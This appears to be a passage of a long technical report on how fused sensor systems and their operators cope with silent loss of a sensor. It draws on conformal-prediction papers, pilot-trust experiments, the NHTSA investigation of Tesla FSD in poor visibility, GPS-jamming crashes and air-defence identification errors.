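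Zaffran and colleagues also tested the methods on records of 28,855 trauma patients, predicting blood platelet levels from seven measurements. The standard method's coverage fell below 90 percent for patients with complete records, while both new variants stayed above that level. Across the patterns of missing data, the variants brought coverage closer to 90 percent and made the ranges narrower on average.

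### A fused network with separate thresholds

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) applies the same principle to networks that fuse several modalities. The system is trained with modality dropout and needs a list of the modalities present in each case.

Each modality has its own output, which adds up evidence for each class. From the total, the system calculates a measure of ignorance called vacuity:

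vacuity = number of classes ÷ (number of classes + total evidence)

With ten classes and a total evidence of 40, the vacuity is 10/50, or 0.2. A missing modality contributes no evidence, so its vacuity is 1, and the rule for combining the outputs then leaves the evidence from the other modalities unchanged. The combined vacuity enters the conformal score:

score of a class = 1 − probability of the class + λ × vacuity

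The designer tunes the factor λ. Finally, the system calculates a separate threshold for each combination of modalities, using only calibration cases with that combination.

Moayedikia tested this on artificial data with four modalities and on three public datasets. One pairs images of digits with recordings of the spoken digits. The other two contain text, sound and video, and the task is to rate a speaker's sentiment on a seven-point scale or decide whether a passage is humorous. The target was 90 percent coverage. The comparison method used one threshold for everything.

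| Data and classes | One threshold: all present | One threshold: some missing | Separate thresholds: all present | Separate thresholds: some missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10) | 89.3% | 66.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentiment (7) | 87.9% | 94.3% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| Humour (2) | 90.2% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

The separate thresholds also worked for individual combinations. Coverage for digits was 88.9 percent whether the image or the sound was missing. For sentiment, it ranged from 88.1 percent with sound alone to 90.7 percent with video alone, and for humour from 87.7 to 92.2 percent. On the artificial data, coverage ranged from 85.6 to 94.7 percent across the 15 combinations.

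The single-threshold result for digits probably has a different cause from the result in the LiDAR table. Coverage across all digit cases was only 74 percent, whereas a threshold calibrated on the same mix of cases would have reached about 90 percent. Coverage with both modalities was close to the target, so the threshold seems to fit only complete data. This resembles the common situation in which engineers calibrate a system with every sensor working and it later loses one.

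#### How useful the answers are

Because the tasks are classification, the system reports sets of labels rather than intervals, and a set can reach 90 percent coverage by listing many classes. Moayedikia gives the average set size across all combinations. For digits, the separate thresholds produced sets of 5.65 classes on average, compared with 1.79 for the single threshold. An operator who learns that a digit is one of five or six possibilities has been warned but has little to act on. The sentiment sets averaged 4.72 of the seven possible ratings. The humour sets averaged 1.72 of two labels, so at least 72 percent of them contained both. The method is still useful here because it shows that the data do not support a narrower answer from this network at 90 percent coverage.

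Vacuity could help to identify which missing modality matters. For humour, it was between 0.07 and 0.09 whenever the text was present and about 0.19 whenever it was missing. For sentiment, text alone gave a vacuity of 0.24, lower than the 0.28 for sound and video together. (The paper says that vacuity for sentiment always falls as modalities are added, but these figures contradict that.)

The absolute values are harder to interpret, because a low vacuity doesn't mean that the answer is likely to be right. With all three modalities, the humour model had a vacuity of only 0.065 but was right 61 percent of the time, on a task where guessing would give about 50. The digit model had a higher vacuity, 0.186, but was right more often, 71 percent of the time. Grace-BEV's routing weight has a similar limitation, and its designers do not regard it as a calibrated measure of reliability.

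Moayedikia presents the pairing of network design and calibration as the main advance. However, the paper states that the coverage guarantee comes entirely from the thresholds calculated after training, and for the tests on real data, Moayedikia switched off the part of training meant to keep the sets small. An engineer could add separate thresholds for each sensor combination to an existing fused network, given enough calibration data. Moayedikia recommends about 100 labelled cases per combination, or about 3,100 for a system with five sensors. In larger systems, similar combinations could share a threshold, but the guarantee would be weaker.

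None of the tests used radar, LiDAR or driving data. More importantly, the system does not detect the loss of a sensor. If mud covers a lens but the camera still counts as present, the software applies the threshold for a clean camera. The method can set a suitable level of uncertainty only when the loss is known, so it needs a separate health check to detect the loss.

### Losses that come with other problems

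Deleting LiDAR data from calibration scenes simulates a failure unrelated to the scene, such as a loose connector. In snow, however, the LiDAR may fail when the camera is also worse than usual. If the camera's typical error doubles from 2 to 4 metres, the ±3.3 metre range in the table contains the true distance only 59 percent of the time. This is why the proof by Zaffran and colleagues requires data to go missing completely at random, a condition that jamming violates.

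Later work relaxes the condition. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) assumes it in its proof, but its methods kept their coverage in simulations where it did not hold. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) fill the gaps in the calibration data, delete from them the inputs that the new case lacks, and reweight the calibration cases to correct for the way data go missing. They prove coverage for each pattern of loss under any missing-data mechanism.

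Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, point out that such a correction is only as good as the estimated weights. Their own method avoids filling gaps and instead learns a threshold that varies with the available data and the pattern of loss. It offers guarantees of different strength:

- For all cases in which one particular input is missing, coverage reaches the target on average.
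- For each pattern of loss that occurs in the calibration data, a version of the method reaches the target for that pattern.
- For patterns that do not occur there, coverage is approximate, and the shortfall depends partly on how well the method can represent the new pattern.

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same population as the calibration data. A new kind of jamming breaks that assumption, even if the pattern of missing sensors is familiar. A range calibrated on ordinary LiDAR failures therefore can't be relied on during a suspected attack.

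### Telling operators how reliable an aid is now

An accurate confidence figure helps only if the operator responds to it. Suppose an aid is right 90 percent of the time with all its sensors and 50 percent of the time after losing one, which happens in a quarter of cases. Overall, it is right 80 percent of the time. An operator whose own judgement is right 70 percent of the time, and who knows only the overall figure, does best by always following the aid. If a display shows when the sensor is missing, the operator can rely on their own judgement in those cases, which raises their accuracy there from 50 to 70 percent and their overall accuracy from 80 to 85 percent.

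*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested the effect of showing pilots a decision aid's current confidence. Thirty flight instructors, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other also saw its confidence, continually updated.

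Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Both groups had information about the aid's reliability, so the experiment isolates the value of knowing it when deciding. With 15 pilots per group, the experiment is better evidence that the display helped than of how much it would help an airline crew. The display also needs a confidence figure that reflects the aid's actual reliability, so it would not have helped with a network that stays 90 percent confident after losing a sensor.

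Another icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two forms of advice. Twenty-seven pilots, nine in each group, flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display, which describes the situation, and one had a command display, which shows the pilot what to do. Accurate information improved performance with either display. When the information was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those without one, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and colleagues conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

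An aid that has lost a sensor without alerting the operator can be worse than no aid, because it can lead the operator away from a correct judgement. This risk is greatest when the display gives an instruction without showing the evidence for it.

Operators can compensate for a weakened aid only if their own information is still good. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes live-fire trials in which 12 soldiers judged whether targets were friendly or hostile. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light, and their rifles carried an identification aid that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. The goggles and the aid's reliability both had significant effects. Based on the test statistic for the goggles, visibility accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in the result, leaving aside differences between soldiers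 and the effects of the aid. In fog, the camera's image and the soldier's own view may both be poor, so telling the soldier to ignore the camera's advice does not restore a good decision, though the warning may still be a reason to wait or move closer.

Researchers have also studied aids whose errors follow a pattern. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) gave 60 command teams, each with one person and two software agents, the task of detecting and responding to threats. They studied systematic errors because many failures of real automation are systematic. A lost sensor causes failures of this kind, since the aid's errors cluster after the loss. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue that people need to keep adjusting their trust when an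 aid's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other sources.

### False warnings, timing and form

Frequent warnings can lead people to ignore them, as with pilots who silence terrain warnings after repeated false alarms. Psychologists distinguish compliance (acting when a warning appears) from reliance (trusting the system when it is silent). In some experiments, false alarms mainly reduced compliance, while missed events mainly reduced reliance. In others, false alarms reduced both, because people came to distrust the whole system. In a mine-detection task, however, an aid's false-alarm rate made no difference to how much people trusted it.

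A fair test also has to give people other work to do, because false warnings distract them from it. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, student pilots performed a task similar to flight control while watching for other aircraft. The researchers varied the alert threshold, the way alerts appeared and the number of alert levels.

The warning threshold affects both the number of false warnings and the time taken to report a real fault. The consistency test described earlier rejects 1 percent of healthy readings. If a LiDAR delivers ten readings per second and every rejected reading triggers a warning, the driver gets 360 false warnings an hour. If the software waits for five rejected readings in a row and errors are independent, the rate falls to about one false warning in 280,000 hours. Real errors often occur in clusters, for instance in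 spray from a lorry, so the actual rate would be higher. Waiting also delays detection. The dirty LiDAR from the earlier example fails the test 57 percent of the time, so the software would need about 3.6 seconds on average to report it, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres.

The software can reduce the sensor's weight after the first suspicious readings, since doing so by mistake does little harm, and warn the driver only if the loss persists or changes what the driver has to do. A continually updated display, like the one for the pilots, can also inform operators without interrupting them, although an operator who is busy with something else may overlook it.

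A system could also interrupt operators only when their behaviour appears to be wrong. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants managed missions with uninhabited vehicles by accepting or rejecting automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some received a message to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. This could reduce interruptions, but the software must be able to judge the operator's trust as well as the aid's reliability.

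The icing experiments support showing current reliability, but they do not settle the objection that operators may come to disregard the notices. Twenty-eight simulated approaches are too few to show how a pilot would treat the same display after months of needless warnings. Designers would have to measure that in long-term use by recording how often operators ignore or switch off the notices.

### What a useful notice contains

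A light labelled "sensor fault" leaves the operator to work out the consequences. A useful notice states what the system has lost, what it can no longer do, and what the operator must do. For the car with the blocked LiDAR, it might read: "LiDAR blocked. Distances now accurate to about 3 metres instead of 1.5. Keep below 60 km/h and be ready to brake."

A notice to the operator should describe the loss only as far as the evidence supports. If the camera and the radar disagree and nothing shows which is wrong, the notice should report the disagreement, because blaming the working sensor would lead the operator to trust the faulty one. The time of the loss is also useful, since decisions made after it may need checking.

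Engineers can test each combination of sensors in advance, as they would to set separate conformal thresholds, and use the results to describe what the system can still do with the remaining sensors. The description should refer to the operator's task. For example, telling a driver that "pedestrians beyond 30 metres may not appear" is more useful than reporting that confidence has dropped from 90 to 70 percent.

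The instruction to the operator needs the most care, because pilots performed so badly when given wrong commands. It should be based on the confirmed loss and on limits the designers have already tested, such as a maximum speed without LiDAR, rather than on a new estimate from the degraded system. The operator must also have enough time and information to follow it. If a car needs to brake within two seconds, the software has to brake first and notify the driver afterwards.

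## Accident investigations of cars and aircraft

An accident investigation can show how the loss of a sensor led to a crash in real traffic, with a real driver or crew, but not how often this happens, because investigators start from crashes and see few of the journeys on which a warning came in time. Suppose a car's software warns the driver in time on 99 of every 100 drives into fog. The crashes would come mostly from the one remaining drive, so almost all the crash records would involve late warnings. The same would be true of software that warned in time on only one drive in 100, although there would be more crashes. To distinguish the two systems, investigators would need to know how many drives into fog ended safely.

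### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when it fails. Tesla's cars originally combined cameras with radar, but in mid-2021 the company began switching to cameras alone. It developed a degradation detector for the camera-only system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. Without radar, the main fallback for a blinded camera is the driver, who can step in only after noticing the problem.

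The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating FSD in October 2024. Its opening paper, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. One killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. NHTSA initially described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. It closed this first stage on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which narrowed the suspected defect to silent degradation, meaning a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

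By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. On the same day it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

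At 100 km/h, a car covers 28 metres per second. If the driver takes two seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 110 metres to stop. A warning about a stationary obstacle must therefore come at least four seconds before the car would reach it. In fog that hides everything beyond 50 metres, a warning triggered by the obstacle comes too late, so the detector has to respond to the fog before an obstacle is visible.

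Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The company estimated that the new version, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA opened the engineering analysis with a second paper under the same title, in which it extended its concern to the updated detector and added six recent incidents for study. NHTSA did not know at that time when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

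In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Reading the camera's sensor more directly could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. However, it cannot recover detail from a part of the sensor that has already reached its maximum output, and glare is only one of the three conditions in the crashes.

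#### Gaps in the data

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is one per 356,000 cars, but this ratio does not measure risk. The 3.2 million includes cars that may never have entered fog with FSD on, and the nine exclude any crashes NHTSA does not know about. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

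Late reports are another problem. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash seven months after it happened. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it was auditing numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA listed no consumer complaints when it opened the engineering analysis. This is weak evidence that the detector works, because a driver who never learned that the cameras were blind has little reason to complain about a missing warning.

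Tesla's published statistics do not fill the gap. The company says that FSD is far safer than human driving, but Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading.

Outsiders can check little of the evidence. One of Tesla's answers from 2025 has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and a similar request of March 2026 covers eight more. When the Washington Post sued for Tesla safety records, a federal judge ruled that software versions and crash narratives qualify as confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Without software versions, an outsider cannot tell whether a crash involved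 the old detector or the new one.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In it, the agency noted that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that their cars had entered conditions FSD could not handle, or that they were responsible for intervening.

NHTSA asked how long the software takes to recognise fog or glare after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching itself off. These intervals would show whether a late warning came from slow detection or from a delay in passing the result on, which need different repairs. NHTSA also asked which conditions the software cannot recognise at all.

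NHTSA also asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested any study of how the change affected drivers. A milder alert can make sense if most alerts are unnecessary, since the experiments on warnings found that false alarms can lead people to ignore warnings. But a driver watching the road may not see a silent yellow message.

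NHTSA also asked Tesla about updates since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. It wants Tesla to state whether these updates made the software miss more real cases of poor visibility. They almost certainly did if Tesla only raised the detector's threshold, because a higher threshold suppresses true alerts along with false ones. A better detector, trained on more examples of fog and glare, could reduce both kinds of error.

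The letter lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Drivers who believe such claims have less reason to watch for the failures the detector misses. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had already told Tesla she was concerned that a new function would promote overreliance and encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. Tesla's own manuals require drivers to stay attentive at all times.

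One of NHTSA's requests is for the monthly mileage in each driving mode. NHTSA did not ask how many of those miles the cars drove in fog, dust or glare, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate for poor visibility.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for an incomplete response. A week before the deadline, it asked for six more weeks, until 23 September, to answer eight of the requests. NHTSA agreed in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight requests include the data on individual crashes, the list of driver alerts and the changes to reduce false detections. As of early October 2026, Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case.

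Tesla now operates cars that have no driver to warn. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the company started commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified the car, which is a separate question from how it performs in fog. If the cameras lose their view, the software has to slow or stop the car by itself, so a detector that reacts only just before impact is of no use.

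### The dispute over driving with cameras alone

Musk has publicly argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe. If the radar and camera data conflict, the software has to choose which to rely on, and he considers this ambiguity more dangerous than using cameras alone.

An extra sensor can do harm. A radar that cannot measure height may register a sign above the road as an obstacle in the lane, and a car that relies on it will brake unnecessarily. As the earlier calculations showed, fusion can also do worse than a single sensor when the software gives a poor measurement too much weight. These problems are a reason to improve the fusion rather than leave out the second sensor.

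In May 2026, Tesla's Model Y became the first car to pass NHTSA's new driver-assistance tests, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA says the Tesla Model Y is the first car to pass* (2026). The tests covered simpler functions than FSD, so passing them does not show how well FSD handles fog and glare.

Cost is the other argument for leaving sensors out. At an assumed $100 each, radars for 3.2 million cars would cost $320 million, before wiring, software and repairs. That expense is worthwhile only if the radars would prevent enough crashes, and nobody can calculate how many they would prevent from nine cases.

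The case for radar is that it fails under different conditions from a camera. Fog, for example, impairs all of a car's cameras at once but barely affects radar. In *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) relays Electrek's report that Tesla's engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, but Musk overruled them. He later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. If the report is right, Musk and the engineers disagree less about the principle than about whether the available radars are good enough.

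The experiments described earlier partly support both positions, since radar helped one fused detector considerably in heavy snow but hardly helped another in simulated fog.

Musk treats disagreement between sensors as a source of error, but for a designer worried about silent failure, it may be the only sign that a camera's view has degraded. Suppose that in fog the radar reports an object 60 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road. The software cannot determine which is right, but it can slow the car and alert the driver while it gathers more readings. With cameras alone, it would have to recognise the fog from the foggy images themselves, which Tesla's detector failed to do in the crashes. A second sensor also causes some needless braking, which can itself cause rear-end collisions.

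The nine crashes are evidence that the cameras and the detector failed together without a timely warning, but not that radar would have prevented the collisions. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA says the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, but its contents are not public, and the title could refer to a single test or to a general conclusion. NHTSA has also asked for Tesla's tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between different versions and configurations of the system. This request may be more useful, because if Tesla ran cars with and without radar through the same fog, the results would be the most direct evidence so far. Tesla received more time to respond to both requests.

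### An air ambulance without GPS

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance, a Beechcraft King Air, flew into a mountain in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Two pilots and two flight nurses died. AI played no part in the accident. Unlike the Tesla drivers, the crew knew they had lost a sensor, and they had to continue with whatever remained, as a fused system must.

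The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the flight in a preliminary report. The times below come from *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, the summary by the pilots' association AOPA.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:52 pm | The aircraft takes off from Roswell for Ruidoso, under clear skies on a moonless night |
| Just after midnight | A controller tells the crew they are 1,000 feet too high. They report that they have lost GPS and ask for a heading |
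| 12:01 am | The controller asks a supervisor to get the jamming stopped |
| 12:05 am | The supervisor calls the military |
| 12:07 am | The aircraft's position broadcasts return to normal |
| 12:08 am | The crew, about 57 kilometres from the airport, report seeing Ruidoso. The controller then clears them to approach by sight |
| 12:10 am | Air traffic control tells the military that jamming can resume, and the broadcasts become sparse again |
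| 12:15 am | The aircraft hits the mountain at 9,950 feet |

The crew reported the loss promptly, the controller gave them headings, and the jamming stopped within minutes of the first request. The pilots first asked for an approach that uses GPS, then for one that uses radio beams from the ground. But the airport's automatic weather broadcast was out of service, which according to AOPA ruled out both approaches. Without a local weather report, the crew may also have found it harder to set their altimeter correctly.

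The jamming also affected another fallback, the controller. Three other aircraft reported losing GPS during the same period, and one needed extra help to identify a ground beacon. The controller had told the King Air to expect a series of right turns towards the runway, but the crew, by then relying on sight, turned left towards the airport and the high ground.

The NTSB has not determined the cause and expects to publish its final report next year, according to Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told Funk that "the loss of GPS should not result in the loss of an airplane" and asked why pilots who could see the runway would fly into a mountain. One possible answer is that on a dark night pilots can see a town's lights but not an unlit ridge in front of them, though the investigators have not said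 that this happened. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a US government safety bulletin, says only that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. The jamming could have contributed to the crash indirectly, by leading to the detour north of the usual approach, even though the pilots were flying by sight at the end.

The military had announced the jamming in advance. The pilots' briefing included a notice that gave the affected area as a coded position and a radius of 240 nautical miles, without a map. The pilots had less than an hour to prepare the flight, and according to AOPA, it is unclear whether they knew about the jamming before take-off.

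The jamming may itself have been a safety measure. Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby White Sands range, explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) that some of the tests involve spoofing. The Army surrounds the range with powerful jammers to drown out the false signals so that they don't mislead civilian aircraft. He thinks the King Air probably encountered this "cover jamming". If so, the Army deliberately caused a GPS outage that pilots would notice to protect them from false signals that they might not. An obvious outage is usually better than an unnoticed error, provided that crews can still navigate without GPS. Humphreys adds that certified aircraft receivers are easier to jam than modern receivers because they rely heavily on a single GPS frequency and use technology more than ten years old.

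The Department of the Interior warns that GPS interference can disable a drone's automatic return to its launch point, its obstacle avoidance, and the virtual boundaries that keep it out of forbidden areas. A drone that is supposed to fly home when it loses its radio link therefore has no fallback if the same interference also prevents it from determining its position.

### False positions and false alarms in airliners

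Spoofing creates a different problem for a crew, because the instruments keep working but use a wrong position. Benoit Figuet, a researcher whose company tracks GPS jamming and spoofing, estimates that such interference affects about 900 flights a day (Hunt, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, CNN, April 2026). Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025, or fewer than five a day, and 421 in January and February 2026, or about seven a day. In an American safety database, AOPA found five pilot reports of interference from 2019, 50 from 2024 and 40 from 2025. The number of reports depends on how willing crews are to report as well as on how often interference occurs, so these counts are better evidence of a trend than of the total.

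A false GPS position can affect many aircraft systems because they all use GPS. It can shift the aircraft by miles on the cockpit map, or show it somewhere else while it waits on the runway. It can also affect the clocks and the weather radar, so a pilot who compares the map with the clock may be comparing two instruments with the same fault. Ground radio beacons and the view from the window provide a better check, as does inertial navigation if its position has not been corrected with the false GPS data.

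Terrain warnings are the most troubling case. The warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground, so a false position that places the aircraft over mountains can trigger a "pull up" command at a safe altitude. A false position over flat land could keep the system silent near a real mountain. One commercial pilot told Hunt anonymously that pilots sometimes have to switch off the terrain alarm to silence it and disconnect the clocks from GPS by hand. Switching off the alarm also stops warnings about real terrain.

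The pilots' distrust has a statistical basis. If one flight in 10,000 gets a genuine terrain warning and one in 10,000 gets a false one, half of all warnings are genuine. If spoofing raises the rate of false warnings to one flight in 20, only about one warning in 500 is genuine, although the warning system itself has not changed. A pilot who ignores every warning will nearly always be right, but may fly into the ground when a warning is genuine. Pilots may also keep ignoring warnings in regions without interference, where the warnings are reliable again. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has warned that trust in such systems "can be difficult to regain".

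People in the industry differ on how serious this is. Ron Hay, who heads an international federation of pilots' associations, fears that false warnings are becoming normal and that pilots will stop responding to them. But he also considers interference mainly an operational problem that passengers need not worry about, and Figuet calls the risk manageable. To limit the risk, controllers can leave more space between aircraft whose navigation may be unreliable. Airlines can also suspend flights. In 2024 Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month while the airport improved its ground-based landing systems, which Finnair's pilots depend on when GPS fails.

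On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight to Grozny in Russia faced interference without a fallback. According to the preliminary report by Kazakhstan's transport ministry, the pilots lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings, and fog made it difficult to land using beacons. After two failed attempts, they turned back. The aircraft then lost its main control systems and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president later said that Russian missiles aimed at a Ukrainian drone were responsible. Figuet does not consider interference the main cause, but he and Ramsey Faragher, head of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, believe it kept the aircraft from landing at Grozny. Faragher thinks that with working satellite navigation, the aircraft would very probably have landed an hour earlier.

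## Silent degradation in threat assessment

Threat assessment means deciding from sensor data whether something is dangerous and what to do about it. Air-defence crews, missile-warning centres and computer-security teams do this with growing help from software. Most of what they detect is harmless and real attacks are rare, so an input can be missing for a long time before anything happens to reveal it.

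### From detection to engagement

In air defence, for example, sensors detect an object and software tracks its movement. The crew and the software work out whether it is a friend or an enemy, rank it against other threats, and decide whether to raise an alarm or fire. At each step, a missing input can lead to a false conclusion that the crew or software treats as fact in the next step.

| Step | Missing input | False conclusion |
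|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar data from one direction | Nothing is there |
| Tracking | New position measurements | The aircraft is where the screen shows it |
| Identification | A reply to an identification query | The aircraft is hostile |
| Threat ranking | Height or type of aircraft | The software's default value is a measurement |
| Alarm or engagement | A message from a commander or another unit | Nobody objects |

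Tracking software keeps predicting an aircraft's path after the measurements stop. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second can be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last measured position after 20 seconds, but many displays would still show it as a single symbol. If the software drops the track and later starts a new one for the same aircraft, a "friend" label on the old track may not carry over.

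Identification relies heavily on a radio system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The defender sends a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with a valid code. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is harder to interpret. The aircraft may be an enemy or a civilian, its transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code, or the defender's equipment may have failed.

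Suppose 5 percent of the aircraft approaching a ship are hostile. Hostile aircraft never send a valid identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, and friendly aircraft fail to reply 1 percent of the time. If an aircraft does not reply, the probability that it is hostile rises from 5 to 84 percent. But if the ship's IFF receiver is dead, it picks up no replies from any aircraft, and the probability stays at 5 percent. If an intermittent fault loses half of the friendly replies, the probability rises only to about 10 percent. Software that does not detect either fault will calculate 84 percent in all three cases.

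The harbour sensors discussed earlier had the opposite problem, because the lack of reports from a dead sensor made a threat seem less likely. A failed radar tends to cause missed attacks, while a failed IFF receiver tends to cause attacks on friendly forces. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet had not answered an IFF query.

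A wrong identification also distorts the ranking. Suppose the software ranks threats by the probability that they are hostile, divided by the seconds until they arrive. It rates a real missile, 120 seconds away, as 60 percent likely to be hostile. It wrongly rates a friendly jet, 90 seconds away, at 84 percent and puts it at the top of the list. At the correct 5 percent, the jet would rank far below the missile. An unnoticed IFF fault can therefore endanger the jet and delay the response to the missile.

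To prevent this, the software needs the same "unavailable" state as the harbour alarm, and has to pass it on to every later step.

### Two systems tested with a weakened input

In *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Jahan, Majid and colleagues (2026) tested a drone detector with one weakened camera. Their system merges a thermal (infrared) image with a visible-light image, and a detection network then searches the merged image. They blurred one of the two images, and also darkened the visible one, without retraining the network.

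| Condition | Detections that were correct | Drones found | mAP, lenient | mAP, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both images good | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.1 | 88.0 |
| Visible image degraded | 98.6% | 98.0% | 98.9 | 87.0 |
| Thermal image degraded | 98.1% | 97.5% | 98.5 | 82.7 |

The lenient score accepts a detection if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half. The strict score averages the results for ten overlap requirements, from 50 to 95 percent. With a blurred thermal image, the detector still found nearly every drone but placed its boxes less accurately, which would make a tracker that used those boxes less accurate too. The share of missed drones also nearly doubled, from 1.4 to 2.5 percent, which is easy to overlook when the share found stays above 97 percent.

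Jahan and colleagues call this graceful degradation, but a blurred thermal image still shows a warm spot where the drone is. They did not test the system with a missing image, and their formulas suggest that it would handle one badly. The system starts from the thermal image and adds detail from the visible one. A "reliability gate" sets how much detail to add by measuring how well the two images match at each point. Where they match poorly, the gate reduces the contribution of the visible image but never reduces that of the thermal image. If the thermal camera went blank, the images would match nowhere, and the gate would block the visible image even though the visible camera still worked.

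Fusion also brought little benefit in normal conditions, since a detector using only thermal images scored 88.5 on the strict measure. With the thermal image degraded, the fused system scored 82.7, above a basic visible-light detector (76.6) but below one with extra training on zoomed images (86.8). Whether the fused system met the performance floor depends on which visible-light detector is the fair comparison. Each test image contained exactly one drone, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms in an empty sky.

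The paper describes no warning to an operator when an image is degraded, and it uses the gate's values only to merge the images. A second, simpler method in the paper goes further and hides alignment failures. If the software cannot align the two images, it passes on the visible one unaligned so that the dataset stays complete. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a working system would need to flag the failure.

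*Hierarchical Multi-Modal Threat Intelligence Fusion Without Aligned Data* (Doppalapudi, 2025) tested the complete loss of one input in a cyber-security system that recognises attacks from network traffic and text, such as emails. Accuracy was 88.7 percent with both inputs, 77.8 percent without network data and 84.9 percent without text. A text-only model reached 76.2 percent and a network-only model 83.4 percent, so the fused system with one input missing was still slightly more accurate than a model that used only the remaining input.

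For a security team, the number of false alarms may matter more than accuracy. The fused system raised a false alarm on 4.9 percent of harmless events, compared with 7.2 percent for the network-only model and 9.5 percent for the text-only model. Doppalapudi does not report the fused system's false alarm rate when an input is missing. If losing the network data raised that rate to the text-only model's level, a team that handles 100,000 harmless events a day would get 9,500 false alarms instead of 4,900. Analysts who did not know the data was missing might mistake the increase for an attack.

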